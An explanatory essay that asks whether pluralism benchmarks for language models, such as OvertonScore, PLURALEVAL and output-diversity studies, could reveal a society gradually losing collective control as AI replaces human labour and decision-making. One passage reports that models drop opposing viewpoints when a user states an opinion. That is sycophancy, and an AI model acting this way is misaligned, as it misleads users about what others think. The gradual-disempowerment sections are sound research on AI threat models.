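# Whether pluralism metrics for language models bear on a society's capacity to steer itself

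## Pluralistic language models and the worry about losing collective influence

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI research that tries to design systems that serve or represent people with different values and opinions. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers measure how pluralistic a model is by counting the viewpoints an answer covers, comparing the model's answers with opinion surveys, or checking whether the model can take up a perspective on request.

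A separate literature deals with gradual disempowerment, a larger and vaguer worry than the one behind pluralistic alignment. As AI takes over more of the work and decisions in a society, people might collectively lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, even if nobody sets out to take it from them. Both subjects use the vocabulary of values, voice and representation, so a model that represents everyone can sound like protection against a future in which most people have no say. Whether it offers any protection depends on what the pluralism scores measure.

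### How tuning turns many judgments into one

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It can then continue any passage, but not always usefully, so developers tune it on human judgments. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes in three stages. First, annotators, people who rate text for the developer, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores each response with a single number. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

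The trouble lies in the single number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the gap between two rewards, r(y) and r(z), to the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z:

$$\text{share preferring } y \text{ to } z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

A gap of zero corresponds to an even split, and a gap of about 1.4 to a split of 80 to 20. The formula doesn't record who preferred what, so two hostile camps of equal size produce the same gap of zero as a group of people who don't care and pick at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That assumption is fair where people mostly agree about what a good answer looks like, but bad for political questions.

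*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that asks whether it should expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

Suppose these residents act as the annotators, and add some invented second choices. Both the broad expanders and the defenders of current access put exemptions second. Of the 30% who want exemptions, two thirds would rather expand broadly than change nothing, and one third would rather change nothing. The pairwise comparisons then come out like this:

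| Answer | First choice | Share choosing it over broad expansion | Share choosing it over exemptions | Share choosing it over current access | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | – | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Expand with exemptions | 30% | 50% | – | 80% | 65% |
| Keep current access | 20% | 30% | 20% | – | 25% |

The reward model in effect learns the last column. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average success against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score, so real systems only approximate it. Expanding with exemptions wins, although it is the first choice of fewer than a third of residents. Halpern and colleagues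 explain that this is typical because the Borda rule favours answers that few people strongly object to over answers with intense but divided support, and its critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

A compromise may well be the right policy for the city, but the tuned model leans towards exemptions whoever is asking, and nobody could work out the 50, 30 and 20 split from its answers. The last stage of tuning can make this lean much stronger, because a developer who pushes hard for high rewards can turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in how often the model gives that answer. Many developers also replace each split in the data with the majority's choice before training, so an 80 to 20 preference for exemptions over current access looks the same as a unanimous one.

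Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The reward model is not given users' incomes, so it cannot distinguish a useless answer from one that is vital to a minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that such losses accumulate, since a person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once.

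Some developers train models against a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, but this does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose the principles and settle the conflicts between them. Halpern and colleagues regard this as the same aggregation problem, applied to principles. Still, combining people's feedback does not have to erase minority views. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that developers could design the aggregation to preserve disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues built one such method. Their reward model estimates a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number, so a response that divides people gets a wide spread.

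### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what a model should do instead of collapsing disagreement into one answer. It distinguishes three forms of pluralism.

Overton pluralism means a model's answer covers the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer about car-free streets meets this standard if it sets out all three positions, regardless of how many residents hold each one.

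Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked to. In Wu and Bodhwani's version of the street question, the user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first. The model passes if it explains that priority and follows it coherently. Merely changing its answer in response to the instruction is not enough.

Distributional pluralism means a model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does. If a hundred people asked the model the street question, around 50 should get the case for broad expansion, 30 the case for exemptions and 20 the case for current access. The reference population is the people whose recorded opinions set those targets.

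A model can meet one of these goals and miss another. A model that lists all three positions in every reply has excellent coverage, but it gives everybody the same reply, so there are no shares to compare with the city's. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet all three goals, and they recommend different forms of pluralism for different uses. Someone seeking advice probably needs the range of views, while a researcher simulating a survey needs the shares. Their results also gave researchers an early reason to measure pluralism, because the tuned models they tested in 2024 mostly matched human survey answers less well than the same models did before tuning.

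All of this concerns what a model writes. The council decides whether the city expands its car-free streets, and the second literature is about why a council would care what residents think.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the worry is *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues first argue that governments, companies and cultural institutions have served people tolerably well, partly out of good intentions but also because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and votes, so an institution that neglected people for too long ran short of something it needed.

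AI can remove that need, and people who lose influence in one area are then in a weaker position in others. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply than people, firms that insist on human workers become less competitive, and the same pressure applies to decision-making. Workers who lose their wages also lose much of their influence as customers and taxpayers. A state that draws its revenue mainly from taxes on AI profits then has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. AI also gives that state more influence over culture and behaviour than any government has had, which may make it harder for citizens to organise and resist.

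This process can happen even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent it, and they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They expect the result to be global and permanent, and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

In the city, the process might look undramatic. Suppose most of the council's revenue comes to depend on a few data centres, and AI systems draft the traffic plans. The council still consults residents on car-free streets, and they still split 50/30/20. But shops, employers and the tax office no longer depend on the residents, and the plan goes ahead in whatever form suits the people and systems the council now depends on. Kulveit gives a comparable real case in an online exchange, *Also very rough response*: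 Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the king, who once had a great deal of say in the matter and now has very little.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the dependence step more formally, using a bargaining model in which an AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. In response to the objection that institutions will protect people anyway, the paper concedes that laws would do so if they remained binding after humans lost their leverage. The disagreement is over whether laws would remain binding once nobody powerful needed them to.

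The worry about losing collective influence is a hypothesis based on incentives, and no society has yet gone through the whole process. Tom Davidson raises the main doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where he argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI after all or end with power concentrated among some humans, not lost by all of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance.

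Davidson's doubt matters a great deal for how much to fear extinction, but much less for the city's residents. If a few dozen owners and officials decide among themselves what happens to the streets, the public has still lost its say. Davidson finds the argument far more persuasive as an account of how most people could lose power while a small elite keeps it. People can resist a loss only if they notice it, which is a reason to want a measurement that would show it early.

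### Could a pluralism score show the loss?

On car-free streets, a model that does everything Sorensen and colleagues ask for would lay out all three positions when a user wants an overview. It would argue faithfully from the standpoint of a wheelchair user, a shopkeeper or a cyclist on request, and its answers would split 50/30/20 when a survey researcher samples them. If the city had this model both before and after the council stopped needing its residents, could the model score perfectly on pluralism both times, with nothing in the scores to show that the public had lost its say?

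There is some reason to expect a connection between pluralism metrics and a society's steering capacity. If residents learn about the traffic plan mostly from a chatbot that never mentions the case for current access, the 20% who favour current access may not discover how many they are, and their neighbours may never hear their reasons. Steering capacity is a society's ability to set and revise shared goals and to make outcomes follow them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in much the same two parts. A model that narrows what people hear could plausibly damage a society's ability to set and revise its goals, and a coverage score might detect that narrowing.

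The argument against a connection is that a model can reflect every opinion in the city without giving residents any power. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a system can have pluralism in its outputs without pluralism in authority, where the people it affects can contest and revise the decisions behind it. Mushkani means authority over the AI system itself. Authority over the streets is a step further removed from the model's answers, and a score that compares those answers with residents' opinions has no obvious way to show who decided, or whether a different split among residents would have led to different streets.

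## What it means for a society to steer

A city's residents have most of what it takes to steer it if its streets would have turned out differently had they wanted something else. A full definition also has to account for where their wishes come from and how easily someone else could stop those wishes from shaping the streets.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to reliably achieve them. A goal is any state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of states, any of which would satisfy them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because they had no reliable way to win. Likewise, residents don't control their streets if the streets would have turned out the same whatever they did, or if they got the streets they wanted by luck.

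Control in this sense is always held by someone over something. A mayor may have complete control over the streets while the residents have none, and residents who lose a fight over one junction may still control the city's transport policy. Chin and colleagues also distinguish the entity, which sets goals, from the system, which achieves them. In the city, the residents are, at least formally, the entity, and the council with its engineers and contractors is the system. If AI disrupts that system badly enough, the residents can lose control of their streets without any AI gaining it.

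### Four requirements for control

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity needs four things to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and change them later. A city lacks this ability if it can't agree on anything or can't abandon a plan that has stopped working.

Influence over people's wishes bears on this requirement too. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. These users may still have been setting their own goals, since everyone forms opinions under some influence from parents, newspapers and neighbours. The ability to set goals is in real danger when one party can determine what most people want and those people have no good way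 to notice and reconsider.

The system also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The city counts its traffic, the council picks a plan, workers install the bollards, and the city counts the traffic again. Whoever decides needs a reasonably good model of what they are trying to change, including how it will react later.

Steering also requires variety, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses a system has available. This range has to match the range of things that can go wrong. A heater that copes only with mild weather fails in a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A council that has the legal power to close any street but never uses it against a large employer has less variety than its legal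 powers would allow. Elections are part of a democracy's variety, so a democracy that holds them too far apart, with no way to remove a leader in between, may lack the capacity to correct its mistakes.

The last requirement is alignment between the overall goal and the goals of everyone who works towards it. If the city pays its contractor per parking space, the contractor has a reason to build parking. Tighter rules can fix this, but they usually reduce variety. For example, an engineer who needs a signature for every change can't reroute traffic around a burst water main.

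All this is easier to apply to a city than to humanity. Chin and colleagues concede that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. Still, they find that a loop worked in the case of the ozone layer. People detected that chlorofluorocarbon emissions were thinning it, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, and the bans worked well enough that the layer is gradually recovering.

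The ozone case was fairly easy because there were few producers and substitutes were within reach. Chin and colleagues also count the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as humanity setting itself a goal, but global emissions kept rising for years afterwards. So humanity seems to have some capacity to steer, and much more on some subjects than on others.

### Luck and decisiveness

A person can get what they want without having any part in the decision. The political philosopher Brian Barry splits success into luck and decisiveness in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). Lukes and Haglund give his definitions in *Power and Luck* (2005): luck is your chance of getting a result you like if you do nothing, and decisiveness is how much trying improves that chance. In their example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do,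 that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Voting theorists later made the split precise enough to calculate. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that the calculation needs two inputs: the voting rule, and the probability of each possible combination of votes. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) uses the same approach. A voter is successful if the result is the one they voted for. They are decisive if, on top of that, the opposite vote would have changed the result. Luck is success without decisiveness, so for any rule and any pattern of voting:

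$$\text{success} = \text{decisiveness} + \text{luck}$$

Take a committee of three that decides by majority. Each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Here is what can happen to one member, A:

| The other two members | Probability | Effect of A's vote | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree with each other | 1/2 | Settles the matter | Success by decisiveness |
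| Both vote the way A does | 1/4 | None | Success by luck |
| Both vote against A | 1/4 | None | Failure |

A succeeds with probability 3/4, made up of 1/2 decisiveness and 1/4 luck. (Barry's own wording divides the same 3/4 differently. If a coin settles ties whenever A stays at home, A gets the preferred result half the time without voting, and voting adds only a quarter. The figures in the table come from asking whether the opposite vote would have changed the result, which is the sense of decisiveness that matters for steering.)

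Suppose a fourth person, D, joins the meeting. D votes and always agrees with the majority, but nobody counts D's vote. D's success is 1, higher than any real member can achieve, and D's decisiveness is 0. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) points out that a voter who is never pivotal has zero influence under every probability distribution, so D stays powerless however the others change their voting habits.

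Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, reserve "success" for people who acted, so they would call D satisfied if D had no ballot. The distinction makes little difference to the question of steering, because with or without a ballot, D gets what D wants only when the majority wants it too. "Success" here therefore covers both cases.

Success is much easier to observe than decisiveness, but we can't always infer decisiveness from it. In the committee we can, because when every combination of votes is equally likely, success always equals one half plus half of decisiveness. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relationship holds for every voting rule only under that assumption, and real opinions tend to be correlated.

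Suppose the three members read the same newspapers, so that some proposals are popular with all of them and others with none. If every level of general support is equally likely, A's success rises to 5/6 while A's decisiveness falls to 1/3. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) reports the same pattern for a class of weighted votes. Members of a like-minded public get their way more often, but each member's vote is less likely to decide the result.

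A bias towards the status quo has a similar effect. *Success versus decisiveness* applies the voting rule that European Union governments agreed at Nice in 2000 to a council of 25 member states. If all combinations of votes were equally likely, only 3.6% of proposals would pass. Malta, the smallest state, would get its way about 97% of the time when it voted no, although its vote would be decisive in well under 1% of cases. A population content with the status quo will look very successful under any arrangement in which little changes.

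A single resident should not expect to decide a vote. If 100,001 residents voted by tossing coins, each would decide the result about once in 400 votes, but together they would decide it every time, provided the council obeyed the vote. Steering capacity belongs to the group, so researchers have built separate indices to identify which groups can determine an outcome.

### A definition, and what it leaves unseen

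A society has steering capacity over some matter to the extent that its members can form and revise a shared goal for it, and that the outcome would reliably follow whichever attainable goal they chose. An outcome that matches their goal only by luck doesn't count as steering, because it would not have changed if they had chosen a different goal.

Suppose the residents debate the street question and settle on expansion with exemptions. The council might follow the residents, or it might follow the data centres that pay for it, whose owners also happen to want exemptions.

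| What the residents settle on | Council that follows residents | Council that follows its funders |
|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | Expands broadly | Expands with exemptions |
| Expand with exemptions | Expands with exemptions | Expands with exemptions |
| Keep current access | Keeps current access | Expands with exemptions |

Only the middle row happens, and in that row the two cities are identical. An opinion survey would find the residents equally satisfied in both. The cities differ only in the rows that nobody observes, so measuring steering capacity requires some way of learning about those rows, such as watching what happens when opinion shifts.

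Barry's idea of power has a similar structure. As Lukes and Haglund quote him, an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome, whether or not they face any.

### From influence to control

It isn't enough for the outcome to depend on the public, either. If a spiteful council did the opposite of whatever residents wanted, its decisions would depend completely on their wishes, but nobody would say the residents were steering the council.

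The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes influence from control. In his example, a person waving their arms in the middle of an intersection influences the traffic but only causes chaos, whereas a police officer doing much the same gives the traffic a pattern and so controls it. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) holds that people control their state only if they have an influence on it that is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Individualized means that each person has a share in the influence, unconditioned means, roughly, that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge, and efficacious means that it works. *On the People's Terms*, the book that contains this chapter, adds that the shares must be equal.

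A benevolent dictator shows why that last condition is needed. A dictator with excellent judgement might give residents exactly the streets they want without asking them. The residents would then have perfect success but, like D, zero decisiveness.

Suppose instead that the dictator surveys the residents every month and follows the results. Now the streets would change if opinion changed, and every row of the table comes out right. The residents appear to be steering, but the dictator could stop reading the surveys tomorrow and they could do nothing about it. A sufficiently dependable dictator might satisfy the word "reliably", but the arrangement would still fail Pettit's condition, because the dictator decides whether the residents keep their influence. An ability that somebody else can withdraw at will isn't securely theirs, so the definition of steering capacity should exclude it.

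Delegation can be much better than this, even when it looks worse. Residents might elect a transport commissioner who knows more about streets than they do and sometimes overrules them. The outcome on any particular street may contradict majority opinion, but the residents still control transport policy if they can dismiss the commissioner and reverse the decisions, just as a delivery company controls its deliveries without choosing how each driver takes a corner.

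Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about handing decisions to AI in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the delegate, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To be effective, a right must be usable in practice. If the commissioner is an AI system and no other person or machine can run the city's traffic any more, the right to dismiss it may remain in law long after anyone would dare to use it.

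The hardest case is a power that people never use. Residents might have the power to force a referendum on any street plan by collecting enough signatures, but not have used it in thirty years. Perhaps the council takes care to propose only what residents will tolerate, in which case they have been shaping the streets all along. Or perhaps the council happens to share their tastes, and no one could organise a petition if its tastes changed. The record of decisions would be the same in both cases. A lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025) allows a democratic government some discretion as long as its authorities are constrained "on pain of civic resistance", so an unused veto counts as steering if the threat behind it is real.

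Keith Dowding, a political scientist, calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because the structure of society often gives them what they want before they ask. He suggests that we can tell whether they are also powerful by whether they respond when somebody challenges their interests. If they are only lucky, they will be unable to. Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone can't plausibly explain a lasting match between a group's interests and what happens. Capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on with business, because governments' chances of re-election depend on how business behaves.

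Their objection also applies to ordinary people. Most workers never had to strike for employers to keep them reasonably content, partly because strikes could do damage. If AI takes over the work, workers may keep the right to strike but lose the ability to do damage by striking. No visible event would mark the loss, and Dowding's test would give a clear answer only when a conflict arrived, which may be too late.

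### Whether anyone ever steered, and whether it matters

Chin and colleagues cite critics who argue that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. They also discuss a more radical view from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who describe control over social systems as a collapsing fantasy. On this view, outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. At best, they can observe how it works and shape its conditions.

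Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is very close to what they mean by control. They agree that nobody has absolute control, since goals can fail, loops can malfunction, and other people have their own purposes. A shepherd with a dog can't direct each sheep but still gets the flock where it needs to go.

This seems right but incomplete. The claim that people never had control rules out a loss only if their control was exactly zero, and international action to protect the ozone layer shows that it wasn't. The critics have a stronger case against assuming that humanity was fully in control before AI. Many people have had almost no say in the states that ruled them, and some matters have been under nobody's control. Any estimate of lost control therefore needs a baseline for a particular public and a particular subject.

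The other objection is that welfare matters more than influence. People want good streets, and may have no obvious reason to care who brought them about. *Success versus decisiveness* applies this objection to voting rules, arguing that success is a better basis than decisiveness for recommending one. It quotes Moberg's observation that governments negotiating at Nice showed hardly any sign of seeking pivotal positions. They wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries, whether or not their own votes were crucial.

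This objection has considerable merit. Exercising influence is tiring, and a public that steers can steer toward terrible outcomes or use its control to harm a minority. Sensible people would often choose D's position over A's if they could be sure of it.

Pettit's reply in *On the People's Terms* doesn't depend on outcomes. Every state coerces its citizens, and he argues that this coercion avoids being domination only to the extent that they share equally in control over those in power. So people living comfortably under a kind ruler would still be dominated if they lacked that control. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive and stay prosperous. Readers who care only about welfare may find this unpersuasive.

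But they have their own reason to care, because their luck can end. Moberg's governments could ignore whether they were pivotal because they had allies who would help them block what they disliked. A public that has lost its influence has no such protection, and it can't correct a ruler who misjudges what is good for it. The value of influence as protection depends on how likely the public's luck is to end. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to end once institutions no longer need people.

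## Measures of viewpoint coverage and output diversity

Residents need to know the options before they can settle on a goal for their streets, and some of them will ask a chatbot. Coverage scores measure how many of the views people actually hold appear in the chatbot's answer. Diversity scores measure how much a model's answers differ from one another. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a high diversity score doesn't show that coverage is high.

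### How OvertonScore works

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by asking people whether they feel represented. Its test, OvertonBench, produces an OvertonScore.

For each question, participants first write a short statement of their view. They then read answers from several language models and rate each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they vote on at least ten statements by other participants, marking each agree, disagree or neutral.

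The votes determine what counts as a viewpoint. An algorithm groups participants who voted alike, and for each question it picks the number of groups that separates people most cleanly. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, then

$$\text{coverage}(x) = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the answer covers}}{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x)}$$

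and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions.

Suppose closer questioning splits the city's three camps on car-free streets into five groups, which then rate one chatbot's answer:

| Group | Share of residents | Average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | 4.5 | Yes |
| Expand, but exempt deliveries | 20% | 4.2 | Yes |
| Expand, but exempt disabled drivers | 10% | 3.7 | No |
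| Keep current access | 15% | 2.8 | No |
| Reopen closed streets to cars | 5% | 1.9 | No |

The answer covers two of five viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a version that weights each viewpoint by its share of the population. The same answer scores 0.7 on that version.

The result depends a lot on how finely the algorithm divides people, even if their opinions and ratings stay the same. If it had merged the two groups that want exemptions, their combined average would be just over 4, and the answer would cover that viewpoint. If it had also merged the two groups at the bottom, coverage would be two out of three, or 0.67.

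Averaging the ratings also departs slightly from the formal definition, under which an answer covers a viewpoint if most people who hold it feel represented. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 1, most of the group feels fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint counts as missing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried other thresholds, and the ranking of models stayed stable.

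### What the study found

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions and rated eight models on each. Fifteen questions were about politically charged trade-offs such as climate policy and free speech. The other 45 came from a crowdsourced collection on subjects like work, religion and family.

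The eight models' average scores fell between 0.35 and 0.41. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored highest, and Google's Gemma 3-27B scored significantly below average. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's chatbots.

An answer that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.169, and the models scored higher than that. But even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models satisfied the people who hold it, the score only reaches 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any model.

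An imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524 on the weighted version, higher than seven of the eight real models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members don't all agree on whether a given answer represents them. Still, using the weighted score as a target would give developers a good reason to satisfy the largest group and neglect the others.

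The rankings also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but came last on the crowdsourced ones in the weighted version. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions.

Coverage also differs from political neutrality, since a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most of what people think. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier ranking of political slant, models with better coverage tended to be those people had judged more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage). The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

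### Replacing the participants with a model

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it a participant's written statement and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question, and asked it to fill in the missing rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction gave an average error of 0.70, so the model added fairly little.

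The main result reported for the automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each run replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven, so most of the ranking couldn't move much. The researchers also list the human and predicted scores of all eight models for the 15 political questions used in this test. Ranking the models by each set of scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 between the two rankings.

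Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for most of the mismatch. It ranked seventh with people and first with Gemini, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.68. The predicted scores are mostly within 0.1 of the human scores, but the human scores only range from 0.22 to 0.36 on these questions. The automated version may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough check during training, but it shouldn't be used to decide which of two models covers more views.

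### Why coverage needs a second number

A model can raise its coverage just by listing more positions. If it lists enough of them, some are bound to match what people think, and the rest may be positions that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If H is the set of views that people hold and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}$$

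The numerator of both fractions is the number of views that appear in both sets. Suppose a chatbot lists eight positions on car-free streets, and four of them match the five groups in the table. Its coverage is 0.8, but its validity is 0.5, because half of the positions it presented as public opinion match no group in the table. Wu and Bodhwani add that someone has to remove duplicates first, or a model could pad its list by rewording the same position.

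OvertonScore does not check for invented positions. Participants say only whether their own view is in the answer, so an invented position does not lower a model's score unless it annoys them enough to lower their ratings.

The gap matters more once developers train models on coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small open models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They rewarded a model for the share of reference views its answer matched and for how distinct the views in the answer were from one another. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.2 on their automated coverage test when explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked.

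But neither reward penalises a view that nobody holds. The distinctness reward can even go up when a model adds such a view, provided it's unlike the others on the list.

### Coverage of what people say online

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) collects viewpoints from existing arguments on Reddit. Its method, PLURALEVAL, starts with about 1,200 threads from forums on economics and politics, and from one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. A language model splits each comment into single claims, since one comment often makes several points. The method then groups claims with the same meaning and summarises each group as one viewpoint.

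The researchers next ask a model for, say, ten opinions people might have about the situation. Another model judges which of the viewpoints from the thread appear in the list. PLURALEVAL reports recall and precision, which are the same as coverage and validity. These scores apply when a user deliberately asks for a range of opinions, and an ordinary answer would probably contain fewer.

Their most interesting finding is that when the prompt reveals the user's belief, the model's list covers fewer of the crowd's viewpoints, mainly because it leaves out opposing ones. Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. A resident who mentions loving car-free streets and then asks what other people think may therefore get a less complete picture of opinion in the city than one who just asks.

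The bias extends to judgments of popularity. Mundada and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of viewpoints from the same Reddit thread and asked which had received more votes. In one such test, the model was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt contained a user's opinion. The drop is modest, but it suggests that benchmarks built on neutral questions overstate the coverage that opinionated users get, including many who ask about politics.

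When two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with it 80% of the time. Most of the errors came from leniency, as the judge counted subtly different opinions on the same topic as matching, which inflates coverage for every model. One reviewer objected that nobody had shown that higher scores correspond to what readers perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that a reader would need to know all the crowd's viewpoints to assess this. That's a fair answer, although OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking each person only about their own view.

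### Diversity without a reference

Researchers calculate a diversity score by collecting many of a model's responses to the same prompt and measuring how similar they are. This doesn't require any information about what people think.

A chatbot that gives everyone the same complete list of positions has perfect coverage but zero diversity. If it instead recommends a different scheme each time, and none matches a position residents hold, its answers are very diverse but have no coverage. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow spread of answers can be entirely appropriate when people strongly agree. Diversity also differs from matching the frequencies of views in a population, which requires knowing how common each view is.

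*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of output diversity. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as requests for slogans, stories and ideas. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each model, using settings that allow a lot of random variation.

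The comparison used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model produces so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

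In their main example, Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 metaphors about time, written by 25 models, formed just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They worried that people who keep reading such similar text will come to think alike, and concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training.

### How strong the evidence is

Jiang and colleagues interpreted a similarity of 0.8 by comparing it with random pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is far too low a baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two people's answers to the same request would look very similar by comparison.

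They propose a tougher comparison: responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They picked out such pairs in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings. The top row of this table gives the original figures for all pairs, under a sampling method meant to increase variety:

| Pairs of responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
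|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |

So a pair can easily pass 0.7, and fairly often 0.8, while expressing two different ideas. Much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same request in similar prose. That doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found nearly the same within-model similarity, 0.805, in 15 mostly newer models.

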